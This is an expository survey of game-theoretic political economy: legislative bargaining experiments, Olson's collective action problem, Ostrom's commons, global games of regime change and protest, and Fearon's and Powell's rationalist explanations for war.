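With three patient members (δ close to 1) and majority rule, the proposer keeps two thirds, one partner gets a third and the other member gets nothing. If the vote had to be unanimous, she would have to give each of the others a third and would keep only a third herself. Impatience helps her, because a partner who loses more from delay will accept a smaller share. With δ at 0.8, she would keep 73 percent under majority rule.

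These numbers depend a good deal on the rules, including random recognition, the draw that picks each proposer. Suppose instead that there is a final round, that everyone gets nothing if it fails, and that members always know who will propose next. The last proposer can take everything. In the second-to-last round, a member who will not be the last proposer expects nothing from waiting and will accept a share of zero, so that round's proposer can also take everything. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

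The model also assumes a closed rule, which bans amendments. If a randomly chosen member can instead propose an amendment before the vote, the model predicts a smaller share for the proposer, and delay and larger coalitions become possible.

The results depend most on the assumption that strategies ignore history. Without it, a large enough group of patient members can sustain any division in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Members can reject a proposal that departs from the expected division, because they expect the next proposer to reward them and exclude the member who made it.

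The budget must also be the same size whoever joins the coalition. In *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, Evdokimov (2026) shows that if the sum to be divided depends on the coalition's members, equilibria can differ in expected payoffs, even with three players whose strategies ignore history.

### Experiments and cabinet posts

In *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2021) analyzed the data from all majority-rule experiments on the Baron–Ferejohn model through 2018. The results matched the model's broad predictions. Coalitions just large enough to win were the most common, proposers demanded more than other members, and most groups agreed without delay. Experience and communication brought the results closer to the theory. But after a proposal failed, players retaliated against the proposer and her supporters,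 so their strategies depended on history. A proposer who expects retaliation has a reason to ask for less.

Proposers get much less than the model predicts. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested a three-round version with three members in which nobody knew who would propose next. First proposers whose offers passed kept 41 percent on average instead of the predicted 67 percent. Agranov's survey describes similar shortfalls in larger committees, even among people who had played many times. Voters come closer to the theory. In one experiment, about 90 percent of votes fitted the rule of accepting any offer at least as good as what the voter could expect if bargaining continued. Private messages before the proposal raised proposers' shares, because the other members competed to be included by offering to accept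 smaller shares.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually test bargaining theories against how governing parties share cabinet posts. Gamson's law, named after the sociologist William Gamson, holds that each party's share of the posts matches its share of the coalition's seats. Suppose three parties have 2, 2 and 1 seats, and a large party governs with the small one. Any two parties have a majority, so the small party is as useful a partner as either large one. Theories based on that fact predict that the small party gets as much as a large party on average, while Gamson's law predicts that it gets a third of the posts.

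Real cabinets fit Gamson's law better than the Baron–Ferejohn model. *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* (Kamm and Siegenthaler, 2022) cites estimates for 14 West European countries that put the weight on seat shares at 0.63 to 0.71 and the weight on a party's usefulness for forming majorities at only 0.14 to 0.26. In laboratory committees, however, the Baron–Ferejohn model usually fits better.

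The order of decisions may explain the difference. In an experiment with 432 students in Valencia, Kamm and Siegenthaler gave each party as many members as votes, and one member negotiated for the rest. When negotiators could agree only on a complete division, usefulness for forming majorities had a weight of about 0.5 and vote shares 0.37. When they could first commit to a coalition and divide the prize afterward, the weight on usefulness fell to 0.19 and the weight on vote shares rose to 0.69, close to the European estimates. Once partners have committed, nobody can threaten to leave for another coalition, and an equal amount per member is an obvious way to divide the prize. The Baron–Ferejohn model could therefore fail for cabinets because it combines two decisions that parties make separately, although the experiment does not prove that European parties bargain in this order.

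### Games that are hard to reason through

Agranov and colleagues suspected that proposers get low shares in the laboratory because people often can't work out who is in a weak position. In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob if her proposal fails, then Carol if his fails too. If all three proposals fail, each person receives a default payment, say 20 cents for Alice, 30 for Bob and 50 for Carol. Carol looks strong because she has the largest default payment and the last proposal.

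Working backward gives a different answer:

| Round reached | Proposer | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Carol | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Second | Bob | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| First | Alice | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the third round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, because Bob's costs 30, and keep the other 80 cents. Bob can foresee this, so in the second round he would also buy Alice's vote for 20 cents, because Carol's would cost him 80. Carol therefore expects nothing if Alice's first-round proposal fails. Alice can offer her nothing and keep the whole dollar, since Carol is indifferent and votes yes.

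The experiment used committees of three and games of one, two or three rounds. In the one-round game, the default payments were 5 percent of the prize for the proposer, 5 percent for another member and 90 percent for the third, so the other member with a 5 percent default was obviously the cheaper partner. The two-round game used the same percentages, with one of the 5 percent defaults going to the second proposer. The member with the 90 percent default was now the cheaper partner for the first proposer, because the second proposer would leave that member out. In the three-round game, all defaults were zero, and players either learned one round ahead who would propose next, got partial information about it, or got none.

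The shorter games were designed to resemble the three-round game with the later rounds already worked out. If the next proposer is always known in advance, a first proposer who reasons perfectly and expects others to do the same should therefore get nearly everything in all three games.

Agranov and colleagues recruited students at the University of California, Irvine, and at Caltech. Average scores on the math section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, are 675 at Irvine and 795 at Caltech. Each group played one game 15 or 20 times, and the results below come from the later repetitions, with the next proposer known. An offer counts as equal if the shares of everyone included differ by no more than 5 percent of the prize.

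| | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposer's predicted share (%) | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Actual share when the offer passed, Caltech (%) | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Actual share when the offer passed, Irvine (%) | 61 | 50 | 43 |
| Equal offers, Caltech (%) | 15 | 25 | 60* |
| Equal offers, Irvine (%) | 14 | 51 | 83* |

\* Games in which the second proposer was a different person from the first.

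Proposers got less as the games grew longer, and equal offers became much more common. Many of these offers split the prize between two members and left out the third. In the one-round game, almost every proposer who sought a single partner chose the weak one. In the two-round game, nearly two thirds of such proposers at Irvine chose the wrong partner, apparently misled by the default payments. At Caltech only 12 percent did so in the two-round game, and 25 percent in the three-round game. In the three-round games at Irvine, knowing the next proposer did not help the current one, contrary to the prediction. The first proposer's average share stayed between 41 and 44 percent whatever the players knew.

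How people voted helps explain the equal offers. In one-round games, the inequality of an offer had no detectable effect on votes once the voter's own share was taken into account, but in three-round games it made people much more likely to vote no. Given these voting patterns, a selfish proposer at Caltech would have done best by proposing to keep 76 percent in the one-round game, 69 percent with two rounds and 53 percent with three. At Irvine the figures were 73, 59 and 51 percent.

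Uncertainty about what a partner will accept can by itself make an equal split attractive to a proposer. Suppose she thinks her partner's lowest acceptable share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she expects to get r if her offer fails. An offer of x is accepted with probability x, and acceptance leaves her with 1 − x − r more than failure would. Her expected gain, x(1 − x − r), is largest when x = (1 − r)/2, so she should offer half if she expects nothing after a failure and 40 percent if she expects 20 percent.

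Agranov and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the game, rather than an innate taste for fairness, produces the equal splits. Their strongest evidence is the comparison between the one-round and two-round games, because the default payments were the same three percentages in both. The three-round game also set everyone's default to zero, which may have made equal treatment seem natural. Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because even in the one-round game, a partner who would get 5 percent by refusing often turned down better offers, much like responders in the ultimatum game.

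## Collective action by large groups

Each member of a small committee can change its decisions, but in a large group one person's contribution may require a considerable sacrifice and make almost no difference to the result. The economist Mancur Olson based a theory of politics on this fact in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that large groups with a common interest usually fail to act on it unless their members have some further reason to contribute.

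### Olson's argument

Suppose 1,000 farmers would all gain from a lower land tax. A day of lobbying costs a farmer 10 and lowers the tax enough to save every farmer 0.05. Together the farmers save 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, but the one who lobbies saves only 0.05 and so loses 9.95. This loss is the same however many others lobby, so in the only Nash equilibrium nobody lobbies. If all 1,000 lobbied for a day, each would gain 50 − 10 = 40.

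If an act costs the member who does it c and gives b to each of the group's n members, the group gains whenever nb is greater than c. A member who cares only about their own payoff acts only if b is greater than c. When c lies between b and nb, the group has a collective action problem. It would gain if its members acted, but each member prefers to "free ride" by leaving the effort to others.

The conclusion depends on several premises besides the numbers, and dropping any of them can change it.

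- **Nobody can be excluded.** Farmers who stay home pay the lower tax too. If only those who lobbied got the benefit, each of k lobbyists would receive 0.05k − 10, which is positive once more than 200 take part. Everyone lobbying would then be an equilibrium, and so would nobody lobbying, as in the stag hunt.
- **There are no selective rewards.** Olson's own explanation for the large groups that do organize was that they offer members something separate, such as cheap insurance, or punish those who stay out. A reward of 10 per day would be enough here, and the farmers could afford it. But somebody has to collect the money, and that is also a contribution most farmers would rather leave to others.
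- **The farmers deal with one another only once.** If they face the same choice every year, they can agree to lobby only as long as everyone else does. A farmer who stays home then saves 9.95 once and loses 40 in every later year. This works only if the others notice one absence among a thousand and respond by giving up.
- **Contributions add up evenly.** Suppose lobbying achieves nothing until 500 farmers take part, and then gives everyone 25. If exactly 499 others lobby, the next farmer gains 15 by joining them. It is therefore an equilibrium for exactly 500 to lobby. But if each of the others tosses a coin, the chance that exactly 499 lobby is only about 2.5 percent, far below the 40 percent that would justify the cost. The farmers need some way to settle who will go.

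Olson's argument also assumes that members ignore one another's gains. A farmer who valued the others' gains at a fifth of her own would lobby, because 0.05 + 0.2 × 49.95 is slightly more than 10. Calling every collective action problem a prisoner's dilemma is common but can mislead, because several of these changes turn the problem into one of coordination.

### Does size make it worse?

Olson also claimed that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". This depends on whether members have to divide the benefit. Suppose the farmers can lobby for a subsidy, and each day of lobbying costs the lobbyist 10 and brings in 50 for the group to share equally. In a group of four, each farmer's share is 12.5, so all four lobby. In a group of six, the share is only 8.3, so nobody lobbies.

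With the tax cut, by contrast, each farmer gets 0.05 however many farmers there are, so a group of four would do no better than a group of 1,000. Economists call this jointness of supply. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) identifies it as the key issue in the dispute over Olson's claim about size.

Even a group that must divide its prize can benefit from numbers, as Esteban and Ray (2001) show in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. In their model, several groups compete for a government decision, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The prize can be public, so that every member of the winning group enjoys it in full, or private, so that they divide it. Each member chooses how much effort to make, taking everyone else's as given, which leaves plenty of room for free riding. A member who would get w from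 winning makes an effort a such that

(1 − p)w / A = v′(a),

where p is the group's chance of winning, A is the total effort of all groups, and v′(a) is the cost of a little more effort. The left side is what that extra effort is worth to the member.

Suppose a group of 400 competes with a group of 100 for the same prize. Solving the equation for both groups gives the larger group's chance of winning:

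| Cost to a member rises in proportion to | Private prize (%) | Public prize (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 20 | 50 |
| Effort to the power 1.5 | 39 | 61 |
| Effort squared | 50 | 67 |
| Effort cubed | 61 | 72 |

The larger group can spread the work more thinly. If people find their tenth hour of campaigning in a week harder to spare than their first, 400 people can supply 1,000 hours more easily than 100 can. When the prize is private, however, each member of the larger group expects only a quarter as much from winning, which reduces their effort. The two effects cancel if each person's cost rises with the square of their effort. If it rises faster, the larger group is more likely to win however much of the prize is private. If it rises more slowly, the larger group is still more likely to win if enough of the prize is public.

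Esteban and Ray expect the burden of contributing to rise steeply for people who give time, since a day has only 24 hours, and for people who cannot easily borrow. They therefore expect broad groups to form in fights over welfare and job training, and narrow ones in fights over tariffs, where rich lobbyists can contribute money. Even if a larger group wins more often, its members have lower expected payoffs when the prize is entirely private.

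Olson's claim about size therefore requires a prize that members mostly divide among themselves and costs that do not rise too steeply. His more basic point still holds in this model, because members contribute less than would be best for their group. Laboratory evidence casts some doubt on that point too. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports experiments with groups of up to 100 people in which one person's contribution had almost no effect on anyone. These groups provided a public good about as well as small groups did, so some participants must have cared about more than their own earnings or misjudged their effect on the outcome.

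### Groups that write their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had changed the conditions Olson took for granted. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) deals with fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to the others. Each user therefore wants the others to take less.

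At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best sites. They eventually listed the sites and drew lots for them every September. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so everyone had a similar chance at the migrating fish. Fishers who found somebody else at their site had their own reason to object, so the group spent little on monitoring. In the Swiss village of Törbel, residents could put only as many cows on the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a personal reason to do a job that benefited everyone.

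Ostrom found that the systems that lasted had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and that most users could help change the rules. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offenses, and users had inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Governments let the users organize. Larger systems were made up of smaller units, as in Valencia, where thousands of farmers shared water through separate canal communities.

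These cases show that people can share a resource without ruining it, even when neither a government nor a private owner controls it. They are weaker evidence about how often groups succeed, because Ostrom chose many of them for their long survival. She also described failures, including Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where competing groups of fishers did not agree on limits. Unlike a scattered population with one shared grievance, most of her successful groups had stable memberships and members who expected to deal with one another for years.

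Group size had a more complicated effect than Olson predicted among 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that jointly protect their forests. *Group Size and Collective Action* reports that medium-sized villages were much more successful at providing monitoring than small or large ones. One plausible reason is that small villages have fewer households to share the expense of a guard, who costs about the same in a village of any size, while large villages find it harder to make every household pay.

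### Protest as coordination

People who want to overthrow a dictator cannot openly appoint monitors or fine those who stay home. They may still act together, because protesting in a large crowd can be safer and more likely to succeed than protesting in a small one. Actions are strategic complements if people become more willing to take part when others do, and strategic substitutes if they become less willing. Lobbying in the original farmers' example is neither, because a farmer loses 9.95 by lobbying whatever the others do.

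In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs no others, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts and everybody else follows in turn. If somebody who needs two others takes the place of the person who needs one, the riot stops after one person. Two crowds with almost identical attitudes can therefore behave in opposite ways, so the absence of a riot is poor evidence that people are content.

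Granovetter's rioters respond to what they see. In the regime-change game, a very large number of people must decide at the same time, so each has to predict what the others will do. The regime falls if the share of people who attack it reaches its strength, s. An attacker receives 1 if the regime falls and pays a cost c, between 0 and 1, in either case:

| | Regime falls | Regime survives |
|---|---|---|
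| **Attack** | 1 − c | −c |
| **Stay home** | 0 | 0 |

Attacking is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the regime will fall is greater than c. Suppose c is 0.4, s is 0.5, and the value of s is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. If everyone attacks, the regime falls and each person gains 0.6. If nobody else attacks, a person who attacks loses 0.4. Everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria, as they are for any strength above 0 and up to 1.

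A critical assumption is that people who stay home get a payoff of zero even if the regime falls, whereas Olson's free riders would enjoy the new government as much as anyone. If people who stayed home benefited equally, no one person in so large a crowd would have a reason to attack. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) write that theorists defend the assumption by arguing that people who took part may gain status under the new regime or feel proud to have joined a successful uprising.

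### A little private doubt

The game has two equilibria, so it cannot predict whether a regime will fall. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a small amount of uncertainty can leave just one equilibrium. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied their method, known as global games, to attacks on currencies.

Suppose people start with no idea of the regime's strength, s. Each then gets a private estimate of s that is wrong by at most ε, with all errors in that range equally likely, and attacks if the estimate is below some cutoff x. Let s\* be the strength at which the attack is just large enough to bring down the regime.

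1. If the regime's strength is s\*, the share of people whose estimates fall below x is (x − s\* + ε)/2ε. Since the attack only just succeeds, this share equals s\*.
2. A person whose estimate is exactly x thinks that the true strength is equally likely to be anywhere from x − ε to x + ε. For her, the chance that it is below s\*, so that the regime falls, is (s\* − x + ε)/2ε.
3. The two fractions add up to 1, so she puts the chance of success at 1 − s\*.
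4. At the cutoff she must be indifferent between attacking and staying home, so this chance must equal c. Therefore s\* = 1 − c.

The answer does not depend on ε, the size of the error, as long as the estimates are not perfect. With c at 0.4, regimes weaker than 0.6 fall. Those between 0.6 and 1 survive, although they would fall if everyone attacked. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which uses the game to explain why capitalism outlasts its crises, gives the same threshold but describes the whole range from 0 to 1 as quiet. That overstates the result, because regimes below the threshold fall.

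The equilibrium in which everyone stays home disappears because some people might get estimates of the regime's strength so low that they expect it to collapse even if nobody attacks. They would attack whatever the others did. People with slightly higher estimates can count on those attacks, so they attack too, and the same reasoning extends to people with still higher estimates. Similar reasoning extends downward from people who stay home because their estimates imply that the regime could survive an attack by everyone. The two chains of reasoning meet at the cutoff. The regime doesn't have to be close to either extreme, but people must be unable to rule out that others think it is, or that others think others do.

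A single equilibrium makes it possible to predict the effect of a policy. If a government uses repression to raise the cost of attacking from 0.4 to 0.7, the strength a regime needs to survive falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Under common knowledge, the same increase would leave both equilibria in place.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use this to turn the game into a statistical model of coups. They want to estimate separately how much people would gain from a coup and how likely one is to succeed. The distinction could help explain why coup attempts have become rarer while their success rate has stayed fairly stable. But the model assumes that an attempt takes place whenever the average gain from a successful coup is positive, however strong the regime is. If plotters don't act because the regime looks too strong, the model will treat them as having nothing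 to gain. It also assumes that people play the global-game equilibrium, which has only limited support in the laboratory work that Baker and colleagues cite. In some experiments, models in which people reason only a few steps ahead fitted behavior better.

### Public news and failed attacks

The single equilibrium also depends on people getting most of their information privately. Listeners to a public broadcast about the regime's weakness also learn what the other listeners have heard, so they can predict each other's behavior better than they could from an equally accurate private rumor.

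Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, start from a version in which the errors in both private and public information follow a bell curve. Let the precision of a piece of information be 1 divided by the variance of its error. There is sure to be one equilibrium, whatever the public information says, only if

private precision ≥ (public precision)² / 2π.

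For example, if the public information has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1, its precision is 100. The private precision must then be at least 1,592, which means a typical error of no more than about 0.025. If the public error is halved, the limit on the private error falls to a quarter of what it was. Accurate public news can therefore make both a mass uprising and complete inaction possible again. Private messages are a poor substitute for public news. *Crisis without Collapse* cites Rubinstein's proof that no finite number of private confirmations can support the risky action in such a game, because the last sender never knows whether the message arrived.

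A failed uprising also gives the public information about the regime. When Angeletos and colleagues let people attack repeatedly, the first round has only one equilibrium. If the regime survives it, everyone learns that the regime is not among the weakest, so nobody can still expect it to fall by itself. The reasoning that forced some people to attack depended on that expectation, so staying home forever is now an equilibrium. If people keep getting new private information, further attacks may also become possible, and there can be many equilibria that differ in the number and timing of attacks. The regime's strength may then predict whether it will eventually fall but not when.

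Governments also reveal information through their actions. In *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006), Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan study a policy maker who can take costly steps to discourage an attack. People infer the regime's strength from these steps, and the model again has several equilibria. The paper shows that this multiplicity can arise even if people observe the policy only through private, imperfect signals. The prediction that regimes below 1 − c fall is therefore best suited to a single attack on a regime that has not been tested before and does nothing to reveal its strength.

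### What protesters do when they expect a crowd

All of these models treat protest as a game of strategic complements. Cantoni and colleagues tested this at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2016, before the city's annual pro-democracy march on July 1. A week before the march, they asked students whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to go, paying a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17 percent planned to go. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone whether they had gone. In total, 1,234 students from Hong Kong completed all three surveys.

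The figure made students who had guessed too low raise their forecast of actual attendance by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with the control group. It made those who had guessed too high lower theirs by about 9.5 points. Attendance moved in the opposite direction:

| Student's first guess | Attended, not told the figure | Attended, told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17 percent | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
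| Above 17 percent | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned to expect a bigger turnout were less likely to go, and those who learned to expect a smaller one were more likely to, so protest was a game of strategic substitutes for them. Combining the groups, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that expecting one more percentage point of other students to attend lowers a student's own chance of going by about half a percentage point.

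Only 37 students attended, and the larger of the two effects rests on a comparison with a single attendee, so its size is very uncertain. Its direction is more credible, because both groups of students moved as expected if protest decisions are substitutes, while wanting to please the researchers or taking a large turnout as a sign of a good cause would have pushed them the other way. Attendance was self-reported, but the students seemed willing to admit to other peaceful opposition. When the researchers let them answer sensitive questions anonymously, support for Hong Kong's independence did not rise significantly, although support for violence did.

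The students thought a bigger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown, two beliefs with opposing effects on their willingness to join. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that some students also saw turnout as a public good that others could supply, or wanted to show their commitment by joining a small march. The researchers expect substitutes mainly in long-running movements under partly free governments, and think complements may dominate in a single protest that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat.

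A survey experiment with more than 1,500 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, run before protests held on the same day in September 2019, also found that participation decisions were substitutes. But the direction of the effect can differ even between a rally and its counterprotest. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, studied rallies by the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing counterprotests. They recruited likely protesters through Facebook and randomly showed them either a high or a low expert forecast of each side's turnout (10,000 or 5,000 in Berlin, 3,000 or 1,000 in Erfurt).

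Among 567 supporters of the right-wing rallies, a high turnout forecast for their own side made people 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would attend. Among 897 supporters of the counterprotests, it made them 5.8 points more likely to say so. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group. These results mostly measure intentions. Hager and colleagues also asked people to send photos of themselves at the protest, but received few from Berlin and none from Erfurt. The effects measured from the photos were in the same direction as those on intentions, though the evidence was weak on the left and not statistically significant on the right.

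The counterprotests had music and, in Berlin, a procession organized by the city's nightclubs, while the right-wing rallies had only speeches. Left-wing supporters were more likely to call protests fun, knew more people who had protested, and could expect more public approval. Hager and colleagues think these social rewards outweighed the temptation to free ride. They did not specify this explanation in advance, and the two groups of supporters differed in many other ways, so it is a reasonable guess. If it is right, the crowd itself provides the kind of selective reward that Olson thought large groups needed.

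*Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) includes both motives in one model, where people want a protest to succeed but would rather others did the protesting. Giving them more similar information, as social media might, increases participation when regime change is hard to achieve and reduces it when it is easy. The example of the farmers who needed 500 lobbyists shows why both effects are possible. A farmer who expects 499 others to lobby has a strong reason to join them, but one who expects 600 has none.

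Turnout at one protest can also affect turnout at later ones. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues randomly gave some Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one march. Students who attended because of the incentive were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Someone who stays home because enough others are going may therefore be less likely to turn out the next time, when the movement might need them.

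## Why bargains fail between parties who could both gain

Governments sometimes fight over territory even though both would have less to lose by agreeing in advance to the division that the war eventually produces. This differs from the failure of a large group to achieve a common gain because each member leaves the effort to others. Two governments can negotiate directly, and each knows that its own decision matters.

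Many scholars thought that leaders go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose. Fearon (1995) objected in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that this explains why a leader might prefer war to the status quo, but not why the two sides failed to find an agreement that both preferred to war.

### The range of possible agreements

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both sides prefer peace when A's share is between

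p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. A's strength affects only where the range lies. With a 0.8 chance of winning, A would get between 0.7 and 0.9.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each side acts as a single decision-maker.
- Those who decide bear the costs. Suppose A's ruler pays none of the costs of war and expects a personal benefit worth 0.15 from fighting. He will want at least 0.75, but B will concede no more than 0.7.
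- The two sides can divide the prize. If one of them must have all of it, the other would rather fight.
- Neither side likes gambling. The calculation treats a certain half of the territory as exactly as good as an even chance of all or nothing. Dislike of risk widens the range, but a leader who loved risk might prefer a 60 percent chance of everything to a certain 0.7.
- The sides agree about who is likely to win. If A puts its own chance at 0.9 and B puts A's chance at 0.4, A wants at least 0.8 and B will concede at most 0.5.

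Fearon believes that leaders who escape the costs of war are an important cause of it, but he sets them aside and asks why rational governments that do bear the costs might still fight. He gives two main answers.

### Private information and bluffing

Suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. B would concede up to 0.7 if its costs are low and up to 0.9 if they are high. A can get 0.7 for certain by demanding 0.7, or it can demand 0.9, which B will accept if its costs are high. If they are low, B will fight, and the war is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand is better for A whenever the chance of high costs is above one half. If that chance is 60 percent, A expects 0.74 from demanding 0.9, so it makes that demand and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

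If B's costs of war are low, B would like to tell A so. But B would make the same claim if its costs were high, because a believed claim would lower A's demand from 0.9 to 0.7. A therefore has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves that when B can make any claim without penalty, its announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A does not choose its demand at random.

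To be believed, B has to do something it would avoid if its costs were high. It might mobilize troops, or its leaders might make a public commitment and lose support if they backed down. Like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, such a step makes a threat more credible by making retreat harder. It can also increase the risk of war.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to sound determined whether or not it would fight, so the warning had little effect on them.

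Governments also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. Russia would not have believed mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

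Fearon is cautious about how often secret military information causes wars. If it often did, leaders who met a firm opponent should have lowered their estimates of their own chances of winning. He knew of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. Faulty reasoning may therefore explain more disagreements about military strength than secret information does.

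Private information is also a poor explanation for long wars, because fighting reveals a good deal about both sides. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. In its account of Britain's decision to fight Germany in 1939, British leaders became less willing to make concessions as they became surer of what Hitler wanted. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". This doesn't fit the simple model, in which a government that knows exactly what would satisfy its opponent always prefers to concede it.

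### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even governments that know everything about each other may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because someone would later gain by breaking a promise and nothing can stop them from doing so. Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war costs each side 0.1, and a war in the first period settles who gets the prize in both. One side's chance of winning a war rises from 0.2 in the first period to 0.9 in the second.

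1. If the declining side fights now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning both prizes. This is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.
2. If it waits, a war in the second period would be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The rising side can then demand the whole of the second prize.
3. The most the rising side can offer in the first period is the whole of the first prize. The declining side therefore gets at most 1 from peace, so it attacks.

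| | Rising side | Declining side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Peace on the best terms the declining side can expect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| An agreement both would prefer to war | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |

The agreement in the last row would give the declining side all of the first prize and 0.6 of the second. The rising side would sign it to avoid being attacked. But in the second period it could expect to get 0.8 by fighting, so it would not settle for the promised 0.4, and no court could enforce the agreement.

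Step 2 assumes that the rising side makes the final demand. If the declining side made it, it could keep 0.2 of the second prize, because the rising side would accept 0.8 rather than fight. Even with all of the first prize, the declining side would then get 1.2, which is still less than the 1.5 it expects from fighting now. Powell shows more generally that bargaining must fail if what one side can secure by fighting is about to rise by more than a war now would waste. Here that amount rises by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8, while a war now would waste only 0.2.

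The declining side fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. Fearon suggests that German and Austrian leaders had a similar worry in 1914. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking either country, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. He thinks this worry made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

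A rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

A commitment problem can also arise when the side that strikes first has an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does, and each side still loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A would rather attack unless it gets at least 0.7 of the prize, and B would rather attack unless it gets at least 0.5. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so under any division at least one side would rather attack. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often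 makes peace impossible by itself, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of agreements both sides would accept, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve.

Concessions can shift power too. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders expected him to use them to press for more. But giving up territory that affects military strength need not lead to war. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which the sides fight only if a small concession can sharply change the chance of victory, as giving up a mountain pass might. By Powell's calculation, if a war destroys a fifth of the prize, that change must be at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war between patient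 opponents.

These examples leave out the cost of deterring an attack, which can be high. If each side has to spend 0.05 a year on arms, after five years it will have spent 0.25, compared with the 0.1 that a war costs. A war that eliminated the opponent might then look cheaper than permanent deterrence. Both sides would save more by disarming, if they could trust each other to do it. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

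### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but thought this rare because governments can offer money or concessions on other issues, or take turns. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. When France and Prussia quarreled over who should take the Spanish throne, the rival candidates could in theory have alternated as king, although Spanish politics would have made this unworkable.

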